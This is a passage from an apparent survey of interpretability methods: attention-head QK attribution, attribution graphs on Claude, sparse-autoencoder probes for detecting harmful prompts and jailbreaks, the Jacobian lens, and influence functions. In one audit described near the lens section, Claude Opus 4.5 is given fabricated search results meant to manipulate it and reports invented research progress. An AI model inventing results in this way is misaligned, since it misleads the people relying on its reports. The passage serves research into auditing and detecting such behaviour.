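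Other heads can also compensate for the ones researchers alter. Kamath and colleagues stopped some heads from attending to "Sally" and suspected that later heads then attended to it instead, much as the backup heads did in Gong and colleagues' experiments. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't altering, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

The formula also leaves out word order. Many models rotate their queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the same two features can produce different scores at different distances. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in the Aunt Sally case, although if the text mentions several aunts, the model should probably attend more to the most recent one.

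A different method avoids the autoencoder and its errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that might matter, such as whether an item belongs to the category a prompt asks about. They collect an attention head's queries q and keys k, and calculate

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for keys that match − average of qkᵀ for keys that don't

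Comparing the two groups cancels out anything they share and leaves the directions in the queries and keys through which the property affects attention. A standard matrix decomposition gives the number of these directions. In an artificial task with two known properties, the method found the right number as long as the head had room to represent both. Swapping both properties between two positions then moved all the attention from one position to the other.

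Results in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B were less complete. In lists of fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each category corresponded to a single direction, but swapping these directions moved only some of the attention. In prompts that put jam in one box and a hat in another, some heads used both the item's identity and its place in the order to find the right box, and swapping both moved most of the attention. The method requires someone to guess the relevant property in advance, so it is better at confirming a suspected reason than at discovering an unexpected one.

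### What one head does across all text

Researchers have named many attention heads after what the heads do in narrow tests. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists heads that compare numbers, move names and retrieve information from long contexts. But these names can be misleading. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that a head that predicts the next item in a sequence also completes acronyms. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only 14 heads in GPT-2 small that might have a single function, which suggests that about 90% have at least two.

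Researchers have a good description of what at least one attention head mainly does. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that, across GPT-2 small's training text, one head's main role is to make the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. Some of the findings also held in larger models, but the researchers could not explain the mechanism there.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying attention heads on ordinary text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its simplest case is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. QK attribution shows that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction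 head would.

Another head has three unrelated jobs. Anthropic had previously studied how it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years. The model reads 1776 as "1" followed by "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three jobs, which together covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at.

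When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This limit had not shown up in the attention maps or the QK attributions. Because the model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, it would be natural to conclude that the head handles all of them. That conclusion is wrong for only 13 of the 1,000 years, so someone could look at a great many examples without noticing the error.

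The third head had selected option B in the multiple-choice question, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also operated in dialogues and in tasks that ask whether a text is positive or negative. In each case, when the model was about to produce something that matched content it had marked as relevant, the head seemed to attend to that content. The features differed each time, but the head's key weights mapped many of them to similar keys. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, though they looked at only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced.

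For the last head, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This results from the head's weights. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head converts the countries into queries and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives a country's own cities lower scores than foreign ones.

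On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some examples didn't involve places, and others had no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, as the rule about foreign places predicts. But replacing it with other African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27, so being a foreign country doesn't fully explain the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head.

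### Whether the query-key half is already legible

These findings seem to contradict the computer scientist Mark Oskin's claim, in *Legible-by-Construction* (July 2026), that the QK circuit is "already legible" because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it. Oskin therefore left this half of the attention head unchanged and redesigned the value half. One version limits each number in the value vector to between 0 and 1, so that it can act as a detector for one feature. In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62% of these numbers became selective detectors, with little loss of quality. Oskin trained each design only once.

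The claim holds only for where a head attends, not why. The 0.87 weight from "Ivory" to "a" is easy to plot, but finding even part of the reason for it took a search for the earlier head and several altered texts. Luger and colleagues found that the OV circuit simply copied information in the rhyming head and the answer-selection head, and that the complexity was in the QK circuit. A more readable OV circuit would not have helped much with either head. It might help with the banana heads, which turn features of "banana" into a signal about whether a statement is plausible. Kamath and colleagues don't yet know exactly what information those heads use.

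Other researchers have tried to simplify the QK side by changing the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training makes each head attend to fewer tokens, which leaves fewer connections to explain. The researchers then traced one connection to features for "large" and "opposite", which the model used to get from "large" to "small". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies the need for this extra training as the method's main limitation. Another limitation is that the explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

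### Computations that span several heads

All these studies treat the attention head as the unit to explain, which may be a mistake. Jermyn and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer and let each of the substitute's features use any combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that models spread some attention features across several heads.

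*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to study such features. The lead researchers work at Goodfire, and their method divides a model's parameters instead of its activity. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few matter for any given token. The model must also keep working when the method switches off the other pieces in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

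They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 70B. In its second attention layer they found 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, which form 720 possible pairs. Each piece can span all the heads in the layer. One head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But removing a single query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in that head and in every other head that had attended to them strongly.

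Another pair of pieces detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query piece responds to the verb and the key piece to "it". The detector sometimes wrongly attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The explanation accounts for these mistakes as well as the successes, which counts in its favour.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case of an attention feature spread across several heads in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in several together. Bushnaq and colleagues' first example, attention to the previous token, probably doesn't qualify because it is already visible in individual heads, though it does show that several heads share a computation. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have "barely scratched the surface" of attention in their small model.

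### Predicting attention on new text

A written rule or a computer program is easier to check than a general description because it makes definite predictions. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict when features in the output of GPT-2 small's attention heads become active. One kind of rule requires one thing to appear after another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. A second kind describes exceptions, such as Montreal, and a third depends on how many times a word appears.

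One feature became active at the end of web addresses unless they contained "twitter", which drew the attention away. Someone looking only at examples that activated the feature would probably miss this exception, because the feature is inactive when it applies. Friedman and colleagues tested such exceptions in the first layer by adding the distracting word to other texts, and the features' activity fell. Rules that include such exceptions therefore capture some of the competition between positions that Kamath and colleagues have to look for by hand.

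About 100 of the simple two-part rules were enough to describe most features well, but the test only measured how well the rules separated the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all. It left out the difficult cases in between. The rules also worked less well in later layers, and a list of 100 rules for one feature is hard to keep in mind, even if each rule is simple.

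Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had an AI model examine the attention patterns of each head in four language models and write a Python program to reproduce them from the text alone. They scored each program on new text by dividing the overlap between its weights and the real ones by their union:

score = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

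They then replaced heads' attention patterns with the best-fitting programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) by as little as 16%. Replacing 30 to 40% did not significantly reduce accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

However, a program can score well without capturing anything interesting. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and uses the other 0.2 for something useful. A program that always attends to the first token has an overlap of 0.8 and a union of 1.2, so it scores 67%. The paper gives the average score for GPT-2 as 69% in its main text and 61% in its appendix, and programs of roughly this kind were the best fit for many of GPT-2's heads. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs was no better than switching them off until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced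 or switched off. In GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing heads with programs was better at every level tested.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the AI had written for a different head. The programs predict a good deal of attention on new text, but the AI often failed to identify what a head was doing from its examples. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully characterised the heads of any model.

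An attention pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many small models trained on tasks such as classifying sequences of brackets. Models with attention patterns that tracked rule violations were more likely to apply hierarchical rules to unfamiliar inputs, even though experiments suggested that those same patterns suppressed this behaviour. Such a pattern could help someone predict how a model will behave, but strengthening it to encourage that behaviour might have the opposite effect.

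Luger and colleagues would like to have another AI model check a written description of the answer-selection head against every example in their data and flag the examples that don't fit. They can't do this yet because they don't have a description precise enough for an example to contradict.

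## How much of a large model has been explained

Estimates of how much anyone understands about large language models range from Hilton's 0.01% to Cammarata's 90%. Such a percentage could measure at least four things: the share of neurons researchers have labelled, the share of a model's activity they can reconstruct, the share of prompts on which they can trace the answer, or the share of answers they can predict.

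### Four percentages for one model

Suppose researchers have labelled nine of a model's ten neurons. On a typical prompt, each labelled neuron has an activity of 1 and the unlabelled one has an activity of 4. Researchers usually measure reconstruction by squared activity, and the labelled neurons account for 9 of the total of 25. On 20 test prompts, the researchers can trace only 3 answers, because the unlabelled neuron affects the rest. But they correctly predict 16 of the 20, because they have noticed that the model nearly always answers yes.

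| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons labelled | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Activity reconstructed | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Prompts explained | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Answers predicted | 16 of 20 | 80% |

The 80% required no knowledge of the model's insides.

Even the share of features with labels depends on how it is averaged. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, warn that a plain average over a sparse autoencoder's features gives too little weight to the most frequently active ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 features have good labels but are each active on only one token in 1,000, while the other 10 have no clear meaning and are each active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the features have labels, but an average token has about one labelled feature and five unlabelled ones active, so only about 17% of the active features have labels. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting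 each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The best-known figure for prompts explained comes from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that led a model to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives. A transcoder instead takes what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can replace the neurons. At layer n it computes

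a_n = JumpReLU(E_n x_n)

y_n ≈ D_1n a_1 + D_2n a_2 + … + D_nn a_n

Here x_n is the residual stream, a_n lists the feature strengths, and y_n is the output of the model's own neurons. E_n and the D matrices are learned, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line lets features from earlier layers contribute to later ones, which makes the graphs much simpler. Training works much as it does for an autoencoder.

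Researchers can build a replacement model by swapping the features in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model got right but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

Half is too low for studying a particular answer, so the researchers patch the replacement for each prompt. At every layer and position, they calculate the difference between the real neurons' output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an error node. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The patched model's output then matches the original exactly, but this is true by construction. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply all of the neurons' output.

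The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each edge's value is the strength of the node it starts from multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3.0 from a feature for saying a capital, 2.5 from "Texas", 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 1.5 from error nodes. The total is 7.5. The fifth that comes from error nodes is unexplained, and it can't be traced further back because error nodes have no incoming edges.

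Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts their number tenfold but loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still remain, so people group related features by hand and name each group.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then the capital of Texas as Austin.

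The graph contained the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activated others that favour saying the name of a capital, and these combined with the "Texas" features to favour "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this route, so the model seems to have used both.

This describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer by a different mechanism than Claude does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in Claude itself, pushing each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

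For the most demanding test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that city. Some swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

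The graph doesn't show why attention heads moved information from "Dallas" to later positions, a question researchers later studied using QK attribution. It also doesn't identify the text from which the model learned that Dallas is in Texas.

### What "about a quarter" means

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they said the share was hard to quantify precisely. They chose the prompts themselves rather than taking a random sample of what users ask, and they judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure is not the share of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they understood. Even in the successful cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

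A failure to find a feature can also be hard to interpret. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers often found that features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began. Changing these features changed the line's ending. The researchers found them in about half the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

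### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

Features that researchers can label should be useful in practice. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. They used activity from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

Smith and colleagues trained detectors to spot harmful prompts, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards, and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters. The researchers expected detectors built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because such detectors would have less opportunity to learn accidental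 patterns.

The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream with weights learned from labelled examples. The researchers scored it by how likely it was to rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

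The autoencoder failed to capture some of the relevant information. A linear probe given the reconstructed activity instead of the original did only 0.002 worse on familiar prompts but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. Losing information that hardly matters on ordinary text can therefore become important when the text changes.

Other groups got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent gain over simple baselines, although two of its authors also worked on the Google DeepMind study. The same group suggests in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. The strongest contrary result that Smith and colleagues discuss came from Anthropic, where autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. The Anthropic researchers used each feature's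 highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method sometimes beat probes that read a single token, but did not reliably beat probes that use attention to collect evidence from the whole prompt.

Perhaps the autoencoders worked as intended and "harmful intent" isn't one of the concepts Gemma uses. Tests on artificial data avoid this problem because the researchers choose the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in such data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. An autoencoder can reconstruct activity well from the wrong features. For example, if two concepts nearly always occur together, it can use one feature for the pair without representing either concept separately.

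These results are good evidence against treating an autoencoder's features as a list of the model's concepts. The features are still useful because they can reveal something unexpected, whereas someone using a linear probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. They doubt that transcoders will transform the field either, but the Sacramento experiment only requires a group of features that represents California well enough to change the answer as predicted, whether or not those features are the model's true concepts.

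### The Jacobian lens

The word-linked patterns that Anthropic described in July 2026 come from the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no autoencoder (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It turns the activity at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

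An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by W_U, the matrix that normally converts the last layer into scores for tokens. This works badly in earlier layers, which represent things differently. The Jacobian lens first translates from layer n to the final layer:

J_n = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_n

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_n h_n))

h_n is the residual stream at layer n, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Each entry in J_n measures how much, on average, one number at the final layer changes when one number at layer n changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts and, within each prompt, the effects on the current position and all later ones. For example, if a small increase in one number raises another by three times as much in one text, raises it by the same amount in a second, and lowers it by the same amount in a third, the average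 is 1. Averaging keeps the general tendency to say a word and removes much of what is specific to one text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this one, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

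The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude used the concept to work out the answer. The researchers also compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and with a tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final predictions. On six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps most reliably. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead.

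### A small share of the activity with a large effect

The lens's directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activity at any layer, but in one experiment the part they captured affected the model's answers far more than the rest did. Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for individual concepts into the part that the lens's directions could rebuild, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice by swapping one part or the other, with both changes scaled to the same size. Swapping the part the lens could rebuild put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

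A method that reconstructed only the other 93% would therefore look far more complete but be much less useful for explaining which sport the model named. That 93% does matter for other tasks. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in its language, named Victor Hugo. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" during the continuation task when no swap was made, so a word can appear in the readout without affecting the model's output on that task.

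The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list that includes "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues haven't worked out how a concept comes to be there, so the lens alone can't identify which words in the context were responsible.

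The lens can still suggest why a model ignored part of its context. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. It left them out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. That is probably right, but the readout is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the swaps changed the model's answers.

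Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) presented an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight in the average, even though some add a lot of noise. The new version sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer. In the researchers' tests, it found hidden steps more reliably than the original, though they describe the work as preliminary.

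### Commercial models and open ones

The Dallas experiment and the estimate of a quarter come from a model Anthropic was selling at the time, and the lens results come from its later commercial models. Only people with access to Claude's parameters can repeat those experiments exactly. The 50% match comes from the small research model and shouldn't be applied to Claude. The harmful-intent results come from an open model, and the recovery rate of 7 to 9% comes from artificial data.

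Outsiders can at least try the methods on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. The Jacobian lens takes fewer resources to set up, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it beat the older lenses even when averaged over as few as 10 prompts. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, concludes that the method has clearly found something significant, but warns against reading too much into explanations devised after seeing the results. The reviewer's team also reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

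## How the influence of a training document is estimated

An attribution graph can show a model getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it can't identify the documents that taught the model where Dallas is. The counterfactual test would be to train the model again without a particular page, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define a document's score as

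score = f(q, θ₋z) − f(q, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters after normal training and θ₋z for the parameters after training without document z. The function f measures whatever the researcher wants to explain about the query q, such as the loss on a particular answer. If removing a document raises that loss from 0.5 to 0.7, the document's score is 0.2, which means it helped the model give that answer.

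### The cost of retraining

Retraining is the reference test for every cheaper method, but it requires a separate training run for each document. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a corpus of 365 million passages. If one training run cost $1 million, testing every passage would cost $365 trillion.

One run per document wouldn't be enough either. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Researchers have to average over several runs to separate a document's effect from this random variation. Bae and colleagues trained up to 100 times on each version of their data.

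Some methods train on many different subsets of the data and use each run to estimate the influence of many documents. Data Shapley, for example, averages the difference a document makes across such subsets. This handles common facts, such as the moon's diameter, better than leaving out one document at a time. If two identical pages are the only source of a fact, Data Shapley gives each page half the credit, because each matters when the other is absent. But Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that repeated retraining takes so much computation that it is hardly practical even for small models.

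### The influence function

An influence function uses the existing model to estimate what retraining would produce. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

The derivation starts from a model whose parameters minimise the average loss over N training documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero. The losses on individual documents still have nonzero gradients there, but these cancel out.

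Now suppose one document z counts slightly more, which adds (ε/N)L(z, θ) to J. The pulls no longer cancel, so the minimum moves. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of J changes by about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The pulls balance again when

HΔ + (ε/N)g_z = 0, so Δ = −(ε/N)H⁻¹g_z

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1. Multiplying the movement by g_f, the gradient of the output, gives

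predicted change in f = (1/N) g_fᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The rightmost factor, g_z, is the document's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts this pull into a movement of the parameters. A given pull moves them far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only slightly where it curves steeply. Finally, g_f converts the movement into a change in the output.

### The mean of 1, 2 and 6

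A model with one parameter is enough to test the formula. Let the model always predict θ, with a loss of ½(x − θ)² on a number x. Training on 1, 2 and 6 gives their mean, θ = 3.

The gradient for each number is θ − x, so the three gradients are 2, 1 and −3, which add up to zero. The Hessian is 1, because the average gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The predicted effect of removing 6 is therefore

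⅓ × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −1

This gives a new prediction of 2. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the formula gives only two thirds of the change. The table shows what happens as the weight of 6 gradually falls to zero.

| Weight on 6 | True prediction | Influence function's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The formula is a first-order estimate, which means it measures how fast the prediction begins to fall and assumes this rate stays constant. At first the prediction falls by 1 per unit of weight removed, but by the end it falls by 2.25 per unit, because 6 is now further from the prediction and the total weight is smaller.

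This error shrinks as the data grow. With N numbers, the estimate is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so with a million numbers it is too small by one part in a million. Removing many numbers together makes the error large again. If someone removes half the numbers, the estimates for those numbers add up to only half the true change.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

A large neural network has many equally good settings of its parameters, whereas the mean has a single best value, which training finds. Developers also stop training before the network reaches any of these settings. The loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse, much as zero has none. In other directions, the loss may curve downwards.

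The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose the curvature in one direction is 0.001. A pull of 1 would move the parameters by 1,000 without damping, but by 9.9 with λ = 0.1. Researchers also replace the Hessian with a similar matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature.

These changes make the calculation possible but alter what it estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the result approximates the effect of training the finished model a little more on one document, while penalising any departure from its current parameters and outputs, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. They expect this to miss cases where a document affects how the model's circuits first form. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026)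 cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data.

### Reaching 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues' paper is the technical work behind Anthropic's "top-down" approach. Before it, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. The main obstacle was the Hessian, which for a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert.

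Researchers need only the product of the inverse with a gradient, not the whole inverse. They can calculate g_fᵀH⁻¹ once for each query and then compare the result with the gradient of every training document. Earlier researchers calculated this product with an iterative algorithm that often needed thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and had to be rerun for every new query.

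Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It simplifies the Hessian in three steps:

- It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller table.
- Within a layer, it replaces that table with two much smaller ones. The gradient of a layer's weights comes from multiplying the layer's inputs by the gradients at its outputs. One small table records how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients. Combining them is accurate only if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently.
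- It corrects part of the resulting error. The two small tables determine a set of directions in the layer's parameters, and the method measures the actual curvature along each direction instead of inferring it from the tables.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries. The two small tables have a million each, and the correction adds another million. The small tables are easy to invert, and researchers only have to fit the approximation once per model.

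Treating the layers separately allows researchers to divide a document's influence among them. They can also divide it among the document's tokens, but the result is harder to interpret. The gradient at one token depends on information from the rest of the passage, so removing the token with the highest score wouldn't necessarily have the largest effect.

Grosse and colleagues studied only the parameters of the neuron layers and treated those of the attention heads as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later measured the influence of the attention parameters in a model with about 1.6 million parameters. They made up 25% of the parameters analysed and accounted for 14.5% of the total influence. Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, and the 2025 paper extended the method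 to models fine-tuned after pretraining.

### The cost of the training gradients

Even with EK-FAC, computing a gradient for every training document takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, and the simplest procedure repeats this for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

One method used a standard search technique to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, and computed gradients only for those. This takes little computation, but it can miss documents that influenced an answer without sharing its vocabulary, and those may be the most interesting ones.

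The other was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. The queries' gradients were too large to keep in memory together, so the researchers compressed them, which let them hold hundreds at a time with negligible error in the scores. In most experiments they searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining data.

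### Smaller gradients

The compression in Grosse and colleagues' method applies to the queries, so a new batch of queries requires the training gradients all over again. Random projection avoids this by compressing the training gradients into lists short enough to keep. Each number in the short list is a random weighted sum of the entries in the original gradient. With enough of these sums, gradients that pointed in similar directions still do so after compression. If P is the matrix of random weights, the influence of document z on query q becomes

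(P g_q)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g_z)

Compressing the gradients also shrinks the Hessian. Once the compressed gradients are on disk, one can find influential documents for a new query by searching for gradients similar to the query's.

The projection can itself take a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one full gradient takes up 32 gigabytes, and a matrix that reduces it to about 4,000 numbers would take up 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, shrinks a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them, so it never constructs the full gradient, and its projection matrices need only about 1 gigabyte. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and a billion tokens of text, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC.

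Chang and colleagues used a method called TrackStar to search the full 160-billion-token pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Before this reduction, it divides every entry by that entry's typical size so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate the result. It then scales the resulting vectors to the same length, because otherwise some unusual documents with very large gradients would appear influential for almost every query.

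### Tracing and unrolling the training run

Influence functions are calculated from the finished model alone. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn, a method that adds up the effect a document had each time the training program used it.

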